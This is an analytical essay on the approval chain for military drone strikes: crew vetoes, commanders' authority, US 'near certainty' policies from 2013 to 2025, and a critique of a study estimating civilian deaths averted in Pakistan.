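The forecast of harm to bystanders is only one of the judgements a commander needs before approving a strike. The people who make these judgements may be on different continents, and each passes on a shorter version of what they know. A strike with a large drone normally takes at least two people to carry out, and several others can stop it.

### A planned strike, step by step

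Suppose American forces plan to kill a man who makes roadside bombs. Every morning he drives alone to a workshop outside his village. A Reaper crew has watched him for two weeks, and a friendly patrol is working about a kilometre away.

The crew and the video analysts begin by reporting what they see, for example that a man arrived at ten past eight, carried a heavy bag inside and has been alone since. Their report can lose some of the uncertainty in the video, because they have to call a blurred object something. If they call it a "bag of fertiliser", people who have not seen the video may base the case for a strike on those words.

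*Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, published by E-International Relations, describes how an aircrew's doubts delayed a strike on two children in Afghanistan. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and drone pilot, interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff for it in 2019. A captain called Shaun had been flying an MC-12, an unarmed surveillance plane with its pilots on board. Analysts and ground staff watching his video reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert under a road, and others began preparing an attack by a second aircraft. Shaun's crew doubted the report and repeatedly delayed the attack. The two people then walked over to a pair of adults, and the difference in height showed that they were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water flow. In Uruzgan in 2010, a strike went ahead after doubts about whether children were present failed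 to reach the ground commander.

The intelligence officer turns the reports on the bomb-maker into an assessment. Raman and colleagues write that the officer confirms where the target is, estimates how his death would affect his group, and compares that effect with the commander's priorities. The officer may also know things that the crew does not, such as what an informant said about the workshop. Disagreement can easily be lost in a summary of a few lines, so if one analyst thinks the bag held food, the officer must decide whether to include that doubt. An officer who finds the evidence too weak can stop the strike by not recommending it.

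A lawyer then considers whether the man is a lawful target, whether the rules of engagement permit the attack, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The lawyer works largely from facts that others supply. If the file describes the workshop as isolated but omits the children who play behind it after school, the legal advice may be correct for the facts in the file but wrong for the actual strike. The lawyer cannot forbid the strike, though a commander who ignored a clear objection would struggle to justify that decision if the strike went badly.

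The commander with target engagement authority now has the file, the collateral damage estimate, the legal advice and usually the live video. In *Clearing the Air*, Lewis, a law professor who flew fighters for the US Navy, argues that the video gives commanders much more control over drones than over other aircraft. Lewis explains that one or two junior officers in a piloted aircraft ultimately decide whether to fire. Most drone crews need approval from senior officers, who can watch the same pictures and consult lawyers and intelligence staff, unless allied troops are under direct attack and the crew can clearly see who is shooting at them.

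The commander may attach conditions to an approval, for instance that the bomb-maker must be alone and inside the workshop. If staff pass on the approval but not the conditions, the crew may fire when the conditions are not met. The commander can also withdraw the approval at any time before release.

Next, the air controller with the patrol gives the crew an attack briefing, called a "nine-line" after its standard items. It includes the positions of the target and friendly troops. The controller clears the crew to fire with the consent of the ground force commander, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*. The controller may be the only person in the chain who can hear the gunfire, and may also be the most frightened. A pilot called Andy told Chapa about a controller under fire from an enemy about 75 metres away. In the confusion, the controller gave the crew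 his own side's position as the target. The sensor operator felt something was wrong, so the crew checked the coordinates and pointed out the mistake.

The crew makes the last check of whether the man is still alone in the workshop and whether the laser is on the right building. In *Inside Britain's Reaper Force*, a review of a book by the former Royal Air Force chaplain Peter Lee, Chapa (2018) compares the controller and the pilot to two people with separate keys to a nuclear silo. The controller's clearance is not an order, and the pilot must also "consent to release", so either of them can stop the strike by doing nothing.

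### What must be known before firing

The crew relies on other people for much of what it needs to know, but it has to check something in each row of this table for itself.

| Question | Who normally answers it | What the crew must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| **Target:** Is this the right person or object, and a lawful one? | Analysts and the intelligence officer identify it. The commander decides, with legal advice. | This is still the person or object they identified, and nothing on the screen contradicts the file. |
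| **Location:** Where exactly is it? | Analysts fix the position and the controller passes it on. | The coordinates, the camera and the laser all indicate the same place. |
| **Bystanders:** Who else could the weapon hurt? | Staff prepare the collateral damage estimate. Analysts keep count of people nearby. | Nobody has entered the danger area since the estimate. |
| **Friendly forces:** Where are they? | The controller and the ground force commander. | The reported positions fit what is on the screen, and the target is not one of them. |
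| **Authority:** Who has approved this attack? | The commander approves it and the controller gives clearance. | The approval covers this target and is still valid, and its conditions are met. |
| **Aborting:** What would make the attack stop? | The commander and controller set conditions, and the crew may add its own. | Everyone knows who can call a halt and where a missile could safely go. |

The crew can confirm that the man in the workshop is the man it followed from his house, but usually not that he makes bombs. That claim may depend on an informant the pilot will never meet, so the pilot consents to the strike without being able to check the main reason for it.

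The former Predator pilot Dave Blair and the counsellor Karen House think crews should at least know the reason for a strike. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) describes a unit whose commanders gave crews as much information about targets as was practical. During the long hours of watching, crews discussed whether the strike was justified. Blair and House believe that crews who agree with the reasoning are less likely to suffer psychological harm afterwards. A crew that knows the reasoning can also notice when it no longer fits what they see, such as a suspected bomb-maker spending the morning repairing bicycles.

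Blair and House praise the "steely resolve" of crews who had agreed among themselves that a target should die. But such a crew may be worse at the last check, because it has already settled the question it is supposed to reconsider.

### How much the operator's judgement counts

Raman and colleagues describe approval as a process in two stages. Approval depends on the intelligence, the collateral damage estimate and the legal advice. The intelligence depends in turn on three kinds of people, whose judgements have different weights:

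Intelligence = *f*(*w*₁ × analysts, *w*₂ × intelligence officer, *w*₃ × operator), where *w*₂ > *w*₁ > *w*₃

The intelligence officer therefore carries the most weight and the operator the least. Raman and colleagues rank the weights but give no values, and they present the ranking as an observation about how the process works. They also say that operators protest only if a strike is manifestly illegal, and usually after it has happened.

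In interviews, by contrast, some crew members describe stopping or delaying strikes they had doubts about. Chapa cites a study by Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, who spoke to more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members. Twenty-two of them had stopped or delayed a strike because something did not feel right, and all 22 believed that following the instructions at once would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other collateral damage. A lieutenant called Clifton told Chapa that he had objected to three strikes that would have been legal, and that the controller agreed to wait each time. A sensor operator called Sean said his crew had held off several times for fear of hitting civilians, and had then been able to strike in open ground.

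British crews have similar stories. A Reaper pilot called Josh, whose account Chapa takes from Lee's book, saw an armed man come out of a compound as friendly troops approached. The Taliban had been using the area, and the crew had all the approvals it needed to fire. Josh thought the man was a farmer and refused. The controller told him, "Brothers are going to die because of you." Chapa calls the refusal moral courage. That seems right, though it would have looked very different if the man had opened fire. According to Drone Wars UK's *Watching, Killing* (2017), a report on a lecture by Lee, British crews regard the ability to say no as one of their core values.

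These accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that operators protest only when a strike is manifestly illegal. Raman and colleagues support that claim by citing a memoir co-written by the Predator pilot Matt Martin, which Chapa describes as particularly contentious among American drone crews. Raman and colleagues may still be right about how much the operator contributes to the case for a strike, since an operator can have very little say in whether a strike is approved and still be able to veto it. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the intelligence officer, 0.3 for the analysts and 0.2 for the operator, and that they are respectively 95%, 90% and 40% sure of the target. The weighted average is about 83%, which would satisfy a commander who wanted 80%. But if the operator is the pilot and withholds consent, the missile is not fired.

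The two kinds of evidence also concern different operations. Raman and colleagues wrote about strikes in Pakistan, outside a declared war zone, where officials selected targets over a long period. Many of the stories Chapa and Lee collected are about supporting ground troops, where the crew talks directly to a controller and may know as much as anyone about what is happening. A pilot asked to strike a man whose file has been through several headquarters is probably less likely to argue that the file is wrong.

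None of this shows how often crews refuse. Chapa did not intend his interviews to support statistical conclusions, and Lee asked people for their most memorable experiences. Crew members are also more likely to volunteer a story in which their doubts saved a child than one in which they kept quiet. Lee's *The Distance Paradox*, based on 90 interviews with people in or close to the British Reaper force, gives the nearest thing to a rate. Depending on the circumstances, a pilot might fire only once for every five or six times he or she began seeking authorisation or was called in for a possible strike. But many of the other attempts presumably ended for reasons unrelated to the crew's judgement, such as a target going indoors.

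Sometimes the crew is wrong. In the Drone Wars UK interview *Here’s their actual stories, make of them what you will* (2018), Lee describes a British crew following an important target who was riding a motorcycle. The crew insisted that the shape behind him was a parcel. People watching the video elsewhere thought it was a small boy, and they were right. The pilot had the legal authority to fire but accepted their judgement. He told Lee that he would have fired if he had been alone or flying another kind of aircraft.

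In another case, a crew was so intent on hitting a moving car that it failed to notice the growing number of civilians around the car as it approached a town. The Royal Air Force has since introduced a safety observer, who comes into the control station when a strike is near. The observer has taken no part in the build-up and looks for what the crew has missed. This is sensible, because everyone else in the room may have spent hours waiting for the chance to fire.

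More watchers do not always help. Lee found that British crews were very conscious of their audience, which could include their squadron's operations room, the air headquarters in Qatar and intelligence agencies. They also knew that colleagues would watch the recording at a morning briefing. Lee cites psychological research suggesting that such pressure can divert attention from the task. An observer with a specific job, such as watching for bystanders, probably helps more than a dozen people who are just looking on.

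### Stopping an attack after clearance

Clearance permits the crew to fire when the conditions are right. Blair and House mention a pilot who waited hours until the target, whom they describe as a notorious terrorist facilitator, had walked far enough from his child. If the bomb-maker's brother arrives at the workshop after the crew has received clearance, the pilot can hold fire without asking anyone. To attack later, the crew may need a new clearance and perhaps a new collateral damage estimate.

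After firing, the sensor operator can sometimes divert a laser-guided missile by moving the laser spot to an empty place. The missile will still explode, so the crew should choose that place beforehand. Chapa reports that British crews have both broken off attacks and moved weapons off target in the final moments of flight. Crews generally cannot divert a bomb that steers itself to fixed coordinates.

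The crew has little time to steer the missile away after firing. In a strike that Lee watched from behind the sensor operator's seat, the missile flew for about half a minute. A child walking at normal speed covers roughly 40 metres in that time. Near the end, the missile may no longer be able to turn far enough to miss. The crew may also see less of the surroundings than before firing because, as Lewis explains, the operator's view narrows as the missile approaches to allow small corrections to the aim. A person outside that view could walk into the danger area unnoticed unless someone else is watching a wider picture.

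According to Lewis, this narrow view explains why some American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen killed people who had come to help the wounded. If the first missile missed, crews kept the camera zoomed in and prepared to fire again while rescuers approached from outside the picture. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported as many as 15 attacks that hit rescuers, and it and other organisations concluded that the United States was targeting them deliberately. Lewis rejects this and says the military changed its procedures once it understood the problem. His explanation is plausible when the second missile was fired soon after the first, but less so when there was a long pause. Whatever the cause, a second missile needs its own check for bystanders, because the first is likely to draw people to the site.

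The last check also has limits that no procedure can remove, because a crew can abort only in response to something it sees or learns. In 2011 a British Reaper crew in Afghanistan destroyed a vehicle that it believed was full of explosives. Women and children were inside. Lee says the crew had studied the target intensely, but it apparently saw nothing that made it stop.

### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

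Josh was allowed to refuse, but in some cases a pilot must. Under the law of war, members of the armed forces have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise as illegal. If they carry it out, they are still responsible, even though a superior told them to do it. An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of such an order in 1958, two years after border police killed dozens of Arab villagers returning home during a curfew at Kafr Qasim. The court wrote of a black flag flying above the order as a warning.

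The American Law of War Manual cites an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The example attracted a lot of attention after American forces killed two survivors of the first boat strike in September 2025.

The duty protects civilians less well when the illegality depends on facts the crew does not know. If the bomb-maker came out of the workshop with his hands up, surrendering to the patrol, an order to kill him would be manifestly unlawful, and the crew could see why. If he was a bicycle mechanic whom an informant had falsely accused, the order might look normal. Proportionality judgements often fall between these two cases. A crew that sees one passer-by near an important target may think the commander has made the wrong decision, but may not be able to say that no reasonable commander could have made it.

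Senior officers also depend on other people's judgement. Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the Royal Air Force, told the campaigner Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK that military commanders receive their missions, rules of engagement and targeting directives from above, after the government and its lawyers have settled the legal position (*Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell by Chris Cole*). He added, "Clearly we would not follow an illegal order", so commanders had to be comfortable that an order was legal.

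When a drone pilot refuses to fire, the strike may still go ahead with a different crew. In his memoir, Martin describes a British pilot flying an American Predator over Afghanistan in 2006 who hesitated to fire, apparently because of British rules of engagement. Martin sent an American crew to take the controls, and it carried out the strike. Bagwell told Cole that the principle was the same as sending in another country's aircraft, though he admitted it was "a little weird". He noted that nobody can lift a pilot out of the cockpit of a piloted jet.

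Handing the strike to a replacement crew is reasonable if the first pilot objects only because of a stricter national rule. It is much more troubling if the pilot has seen something wrong with the target. The replacement crew has the same duty to refuse an unlawful order but may have seen only a few minutes of video, so it needs to hear from the first crew exactly why they did not fire.

Two of Lee's interviewees had become unable to carry out even a lawful strike. One of them, called Jake, had been authorised to attack two men but could hit only one, and asked himself what right he had to choose. His squadron commander was sympathetic and let him continue to fly surveillance missions. Jake later returned to carrying out strikes. In 2018 the Royal Air Force had Lee train all its Reaper personnel, about 400 people, in professional ethics, according to a case study for REF 2021, a British assessment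 of university research.

### How long approval took in Yemen and Somalia

*Small Footprint Operations 2/13*, the leaked Pentagon study published by The Intercept in 2015, contains the only public figures on how long approval takes. The office that produced it was concerned with surveillance requirements and treated approval mainly as one of the constraints on operations.

Approval had two steps. According to The Intercept's account of the study, intelligence staff first built a case against a person and sent it through the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary and a committee of senior officials to the president. The president approved the target but not each strike. The special operations task force then had 60 days to attack. To carry out the strike, it needed agreement from the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief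 in the country, and the local government was also supposed to consent. Under the rule, written on a slide as "One Disagrees = STOP", a single objection was enough to stop the strike.

The lawyer Adam Klein collected the main figures on timing in Klein (2015), *A Response to the "Drone Papers"*:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average time to approve a proposed operation | 79 days |
| Average without the single longest case | 58 days |
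| Fastest approval | 27 days |
| Proposals rejected | 4 of 24 |
| Average time spent gathering intelligence beforehand | 6 years |

The gap between the first two averages suggests that the longest case took far longer than the others. If the averages cover the 20 proposals that were not rejected, that case took about 478 days (79 × 20 − 58 × 19), or nearly 16 months.

Klein finds the figures reassuring because they show individual review at the highest level of government, with officials turning down one proposal in six. Klein adds that the document was internal and written by people who found the process a burden, so they had no reason to exaggerate its rigour for the public. This is good evidence that the review was real, but much weaker evidence that it was accurate. A file can wait weeks for a meeting without anyone learning more about the person in it, and neither the delay nor the rejections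 show how many of the other 20 targets were correctly identified.

Long approvals can also leave commanders relying on old evidence. Approval took 79 days on average and allowed 60 days for the strike, so a strike on the last permitted day would come 139 days after the original proposal. The study mentions the need for surveillance to "maintain" approvals, but this was difficult. Many targets in Yemen were about 500 km from the drones' base in Djibouti, and Maass and Currier report that aircraft could spend half their flight time travelling there and back. The task force also received only about 50 reports a month based on mobile phone data from Yemen, compared with 8,900 from Afghanistan.

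The 60-day limit was meant to stop an approval from lasting indefinitely, but it may also have encouraged hasty strikes. A former senior special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the case from the beginning if the time ran out, which could create pressure to fire before then. In the formula used earlier, an approaching deadline reduces the value of waiting, *W*. In that example, reducing *W* from 0.5 to 0 lowers the required certainty from 95% to 90%, even though the target is no more dangerous and the evidence no better. Officials could avoid much of this pressure by allowing a short extension whenever a crew held its fire because of doubt.

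The local government's veto seems to have been weak. Somalia's security minister told The Intercept that his government normally received advance notice of strikes but that he knew of no case in which it had objected. A former senior Yemeni official said the United States "almost never" coordinated strikes with President Ali Abdullah Saleh, who left office in early 2012. These accounts suggest that the procedure shown on the slide was not always followed.

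### Who may approve a strike in different forces

American strikes outside Iraq and Afghanistan, including those in Yemen and Somalia, needed the approval of a four-star officer and then of the defence secretary, according to 2013 Senate testimony that Lewis cites. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a much less senior commander could approve strikes.

| Force and setting | Who could approve a strike |
|---|---|
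| United States, Yemen and Somalia, 2011–12 | The president approved the target. The regional command, ambassador and CIA station chief approved the strike. |
| United States, war zones | A senior officer, in one account a one-star general. Crews could often act on their own judgement against people visibly attacking allied troops. |
| Britain, support for ground troops | The ground force commander allowed clearance, and the pilot decided whether to fire. |
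| Israel, air strikes in Gaza from 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers, if a strike endangered no more than 20 civilians. |
| Ukraine, one reported strike by a small drone | The commander of the drone unit. |

The Pentagon letter in Manes treats drones the same as other aircraft, whereas Lewis describes much closer supervision of drone crews. Both may be correct if the formal rules are the same but commanders supervise drone crews more closely because they can watch the video.

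British crews use the same aircraft as American crews and do much of their training with them. Lee attributes the British force's lower tolerance for civilian deaths to its rules of engagement and to political pressure at home. Chapa replies that many of the stereotypes Lee wants to correct are no more accurate for American crews than for British ones. Evidence from the 22 Americans in Campo's study supports Chapa on crews' willingness to object, but it does not show that the two countries' rules are equally strict.

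When Britain and the United States share aircraft, both must agree. Britain used American Reapers for more than 500 missions in Afghanistan, and Bagwell told Cole that each country had a "vote" on such missions. The owner decided what the aircraft could do, and the crew had to follow its own national rules. For strikes outside the main campaign, the decision went up to the British government. Bagwell said that "someone had decided" that Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State killed by a Reaper in Syria in 2015, was legally a threat and could be targeted. The military received that decision and carried it out.

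Comparable accounts from other countries are scarce. Chapa's chapter names China as the only other state known in 2017 to fly armed drones abroad from its own territory, and calls its programme more opaque than the American and British ones. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Australia have trained Reaper crews alongside the Americans. They may have picked up the American habit of letting pilots object, but shared training does not show who holds the authority in their operations.

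### Whether authority should sit high or low

A senior commander can bring in more people with different knowledge. The crew following the motorcycle would have killed a boy if nobody else had been watching. Senior officers also see many cases, so they can apply the rules more consistently than dozens of crews could. They can also better judge the political effects of a strike. Bagwell noted that a legal attack may still be politically or morally wrong, which is partly why President Obama kept some decisions for himself.

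Additional reviewers help most when they have separate evidence. Suppose four people must agree to a strike, and each would independently catch 70% of mistaken targets. Fewer than 1% of the mistakes would get past all four (0.3⁴). But if they all rely on the same wrong description of the video, the last three may catch nothing that the first one missed, and 30% of the mistakes would get through. Additional reviewers also block more strikes that should go ahead. If each of the four independently objects to 5% of those strikes, together they will stop about 19% of them.

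A general watching the video in Qatar has no better view than the crew. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, warned that people looking at a flat screen "think" they know what is going on when they know only what they see in two dimensions. His warning also applies to the crew, but they have usually been watching for longer and may be talking to someone on the ground. According to Kuennen's (2023) review of *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, Chapa calls the distance between where someone exercises judgement and where it takes effect the "judgment gap". The gap is small for a Reaper crew, because they can see what is happening and decide almost at once. Sending the decision to a headquarters can widen the gap.

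Delay can also endanger the attacker's own troops. Chapa describes a British crew that watched enemy snipers leave a building, shoot at friendly troops through a hole in a wall and go back inside. The rules required the crew to see hostile activity before firing, and the crew lost positive identification each time the snipers went indoors. The crew almost begged for clearance, but the ground force commander insisted on following the rules. The snipers wounded a British soldier, who was evacuated by helicopter. The pilot said it was the closest he had ever come to firing without clearance.

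The rule should have let the commander decide whether the pattern of attacks, together with a continuous watch on the building's exits, was enough to identify the snipers when they reappeared. Instead, once they had spent a few minutes indoors, nothing the crew had seen earlier counted. The pilot still should not have been free to fire. The people who came out might not have been the ones who went in, and a rule that crews could override whenever they felt certain would not have saved the boy on the motorcycle. The commander was on the ground, so approval did not have to come from too high up.

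For a planned strike like the one on the bomb-maker, the two kinds of authority can be separated. Senior staff have time to investigate whether he makes bombs, and they can draw on sources that the crew never sees. Only the people watching can tell whether he is alone in the workshop, and that may change in seconds. A senior commander can therefore approve the target well in advance while leaving the crew and the controller free to decide that this is not the moment to fire. If either has doubts and nobody is in danger, waiting usually means little more than another morning of surveillance.

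## The American "near certainty" rule and its measured effect

Since 2013, American presidents have themselves set how sure an official must be before approving a strike outside active war zones, and the standard has usually been "near certainty". This standard is separate from the rules on which official decides.

President Obama announced the "near certainty" policy in May 2013. According to Raman and colleagues, his administration authorised strikes outside declared wars at ten times the rate of George W. Bush's. In the early years of the campaign, officials were willing to attack on thin evidence, such as the sight of young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. Obama later said that criticism from groups such as Human Rights Watch, even when he thought it unfair, "keeps powerful officials or agencies on their toes".

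### The 2013 conditions

The rule comes from the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), a secret document that the government released in redacted form in 2016. Except in "extraordinary circumstances", officials could approve the killing of a named person only if:

- they were nearly certain that this person was the lawful target and was at the place they meant to hit;
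- they were nearly certain that the strike would not injure or kill any non-combatants;
- capture was not feasible;
- the local government could not or would not deal with the threat;
- no other reasonable alternative existed;
- the person posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons".

The government blacked out one other condition. The released text gives no percentage for near certainty but requires the agencies to agree on procedures for assessing it. It also does not define "continuing, imminent", although a threat that continues for years would not usually be called imminent.

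The condition on bystanders is much stricter than the law of war, which allows some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. A commander who expected four civilian casualties could lawfully attack an important radio post, but this rule would forbid the attack. Near certainty still leaves some risk. If each strike had a 95% chance of harming no bystanders, about five strikes in a hundred would harm at least one. Like a collateral damage estimate, the condition also does not cover civilians whom officials have mistaken for fighters.

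The rule also did not limit strikes to people whom officials could name. Agencies could attack targets such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores if they posed the same kind of threat and the president had approved a plan that covered them. Agencies had to use all reasonably available means to find out who the target was, which made it harder to justify a strike based on behaviour alone.

### Nomination, review and the president's part

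A strike on a named person went through these steps:

1. The agency that would carry out the strikes wrote a plan setting out its aims, legal basis, aircraft and time limit. Lawyers and senior officials from other departments reviewed it, and the president decided whether to approve it.
2. The agency nominated a person, after its chief lawyer had confirmed that this person would be a lawful target. Its profile of the person had to mention gaps in the intelligence and any inconclusive or contradictory reports.
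3. The National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from across the government, wrote its own assessment. The agency's lawyers consulted the Justice Department.
4. The deputy heads of the main departments and agencies, including State, Justice and the CIA, considered whether they could conclude "with confidence" that the person met the standard. They had to take account of credible information that cast doubt on the case.
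5. The heads of those departments gave their final positions. If they all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the nomination once the president knew of it.

The president had to make the decision when the department heads disagreed and the agency still wanted to go ahead, or when the target was a "U.S. person", such as an American citizen. The president also had to decide on any departure from an approved plan, even when the opportunity to strike was brief. This gave the president less control than the process described in the leaked Pentagon study of 2011 and 2012, in which the president approved every target.

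The third step seems the most valuable because it gave the case to analysts who had not proposed the target. But they worked largely from the same intelligence, so they were more likely to catch bad reasoning than a false report that everyone had read.

The agency had 48 hours after a strike to report why the strike had met the criteria and what collateral damage it had caused. Officials reviewed the list of approved names every year. The president could still approve any lawful strike outside these rules, so the rules bound officials much more tightly than they bound the president.

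### What changed in 2017, 2022 and 2025

President Trump replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (White House, 2017). President Biden suspended these rules on taking office in 2021 and released a redacted copy that spring (Common Dreams, 2021). In November 2022, the White House notified Congress of a replacement, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (White House, 2022). It applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis, 2023, *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*).

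On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and restored the 2017 rules, which have been the framework since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). They appear to be still in force in December 2026, since no public document replaces them.

| | 2013 | 2017, and again since 2025 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules apply | Outside areas of active hostilities | Counterterrorism strikes anywhere abroad | Outside areas of active hostilities |
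| Who must pose the threat | The individual | The group | The individual |
| Certainty about the target | Near certainty | Missing from the released copy | Near certainty |
| Certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt | Near certainty | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Who approves | The president approves plans. Agency heads approve names if all departments agree. | The president must approve action against a new group. Plans can delegate the approval of strikes. | The president approves plans for each country and the names of targets. |
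| First report after a strike | 48 hours | 14 days after an operation or campaign ends | 48 hours |

The near-certainty standard for bystanders stayed in place through every change to the rules. Trump's rules mainly changed who could be a target and who could approve a strike. The 2013 rules did not permit a strike on a low-ranking fighter who threatened only local troops. The 2017 rules permitted one if the fighter's group was fighting the United States or threatened it, and if killing him was "reasonably necessary" to efforts against the group.

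All three sets of rules allowed exceptions. Under Biden's, the president could approve strikes on unnamed targets case by case or write permission into a country plan in advance. The memorandum also did not cover strikes to defend foreign partners who were under attack or about to be. Just Security predicted that loopholes would allow American operations in Somalia to continue much as before. The exception for partners was potentially large there, because American forces advise and support Somali troops who are often in combat.

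In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the rules further in practice. It eased White House oversight and widened the range of people forces could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. An official said in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* that senior officers could attack without White House approval if the government had already designated the target as terrorist.

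### Civilian deaths in Pakistan before and after the rule

Raman and colleagues tried to measure how many lives the near-certainty standard saved. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2002 to 2019, which draws on news reports and official statements. Where casualty estimates differed, they took the midpoint between the lowest and the highest.

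The study dates the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Officials involved had told the researchers that the stricter standard came into use 18 to 30 months before the announcement. The per-strike figures in this table are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
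| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Other deaths per strike | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Average combatant share of deaths | 69% | 95% |

The fall is too large to result from disagreements over individual strikes. Even the lowest estimates for the earlier period give 7.7 civilian deaths a month, while the highest for the later period give 2.8. Deaths of children fell from 182 to 7. Civilian deaths per strike fell by 77% but other deaths per strike by only 12%, which suggests that strikes became more discriminating, not just smaller.

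The combatant share is less reliable. It gives a month with one strike the same weight as a month with ten. If every death counts equally, the share rises from 73% to 91%. In addition, "combatant" here means anyone the sources did not report as a civilian, including many people nobody has identified. The figures therefore do not support the study's claim that strikes eventually killed only their intended targets.

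Raman and colleagues used regression discontinuity to separate the effect of the rule from any longer trend. They fitted one line to the monthly deaths before July 2011 and another to those afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. If deaths had been falling steadily all along, the gap would be zero.

The preferred estimate, based on 22 months on either side, is about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month. Similar calculations give about two fewer deaths per strike and a 20-percentage-point rise in the combatant share.

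The study then simulated what would have happened without the rule. For each later strike, it repeatedly drew a civilian death toll at random from strikes earlier in Obama's presidency. The draws averaged 2.8 deaths per strike, and subtracting the actual deaths from the simulated total left 320 deaths averted by the rule. The study values those lives at between $80 million and $260 million, though its lowest value per life, $200,000, gives a total of only $64 million. By comparison, American payments to families in Afghanistan and Iraq in 2019 ranged from $131 to $35,000.

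### How much of the fall the rule explains

The most serious problem is the choice of date. Raman and colleagues arrived at July 2011 by running a test that searches the casualty record for its sharpest breaks, then used the same record to measure the drop at that date. But even random data has a sharpest drop somewhere, so a result at a date found this way looks stronger than it is. Testing five independent dates at the usual 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

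The officials' account gives some independent support because it places the change between November 2010 and November 2011, though it does not single out July. The study also moved the cutoff month by month and found the strongest result near the same date, but this test mostly repeats the original search.

The estimate is also imprecise. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if there were really no break, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The "robust" calculation, which allows for uncertainty in correcting the estimate for bias, gives a p-value of 0.069, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 26 fewer deaths a month to one more. When the study uses 48 months on either side, the estimate drops to 8.5 fewer deaths a month and the robust p-value rises to 0.144. Less cautious calculations in the same table give p-values below 0.05, so the study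 can call its result significant, but the result is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

The rule was meant to change decisions about individual strikes, so its effect should appear in the number of deaths per strike. Raman and colleagues found no significant break in that number. They found that the average was significantly lower after July 2011 than before, but a gradual decline would produce the same difference.

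The study's totals look more like a decline in stages. Between July 2011 and Obama's speech in May 2013, 106 strikes killed about 83 civilians, or 0.8 per strike. After the speech, 61 strikes killed about seven, or 0.1 per strike. Officials may have tightened their practice over several years. That would still be a success for the policy, but a method designed to detect a sudden change would be poorly suited to measuring it.

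Part of the monthly fall in civilian deaths came from fewer strikes. If each strike had still killed 2.3 civilians, the drop from 5.2 strikes a month to 3.2 would by itself have reduced deaths from 11.9 a month to about 7.3, which is 45% of the total fall. Raman and colleagues are right that the number of strikes shows no sudden break in July 2011, but a gradual decline still affects the averages.

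Even the monthly averages need careful interpretation. The analysis covers 104 of the 216 months from the start of 2002 to the end of 2019, so it seems to leave out months without a strike. If so, "deaths per month" means deaths per month in which the United States attacked.

The text and tables of this 2021 preprint are also inconsistent. The text reports 351 strikes, but the table's figures add up to 430. The text describes 61 months before the cutoff and 43 after it, but the table's averages imply 51 and 53. In one passage the combatant share before the change is 82%, and adding the estimated 20 percentage points would take it above 100%. These problems make the calculations hard to check, though they do not show that the main finding is wrong.

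Other things changed in Pakistan too. Cameras and missiles may have improved, and surviving militants may have changed their habits. The campaign had by then killed many of the most important targets, so officials may have felt less pressure to accept risks to bystanders. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology protects civilians only if the rules require people to use it. That is a fair point, but the rule and the technology may then have worked together, and the study cannot separate their effects. The researchers wanted to compare Pakistan with Afghanistan, where the rule had not changed, but the Afghan data were not good enough.

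Tests showed no sign that the weather or the number of combatants killed also changed abruptly in July 2011. This makes a general disruption of the campaign a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out changes that affected mainly civilians, such as militants moving away from crowded houses.

The estimate of 320 averted deaths has all these weaknesses. The simulation also assumes that without the rule, later strikes would have been exactly as deadly to civilians as earlier ones, so it attributes the entire improvement to the rule. The result also depends on the method. Multiplying the 167 later strikes by the study's 48-month estimate of 1.1 fewer deaths per strike gives only about 180.

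Stricter approval probably saved civilian lives in Pakistan. The timing roughly fits, the officials involved described a real change, and civilian deaths fell far more than other deaths. But the figures of 12 deaths prevented a month and 320 in total are not reliable measurements of the rule's effect.

### The case against strict rules

Opponents of strict rules argue that they let dangerous people escape. A fighter whom a crew cannot attack today may kill someone next month, and no casualty record will link that death to the missed strike. The Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require ‘near certainty’ of target ID* reported that by 2016 some members of Congress were criticising restrictive rules in the fight against the Islamic State. The Trump administration's main complaint is delay. Air Force Times reported that military leaders felt the Biden White House was too involved in approving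 strikes and that this made them slow to act on targets who might soon disappear.

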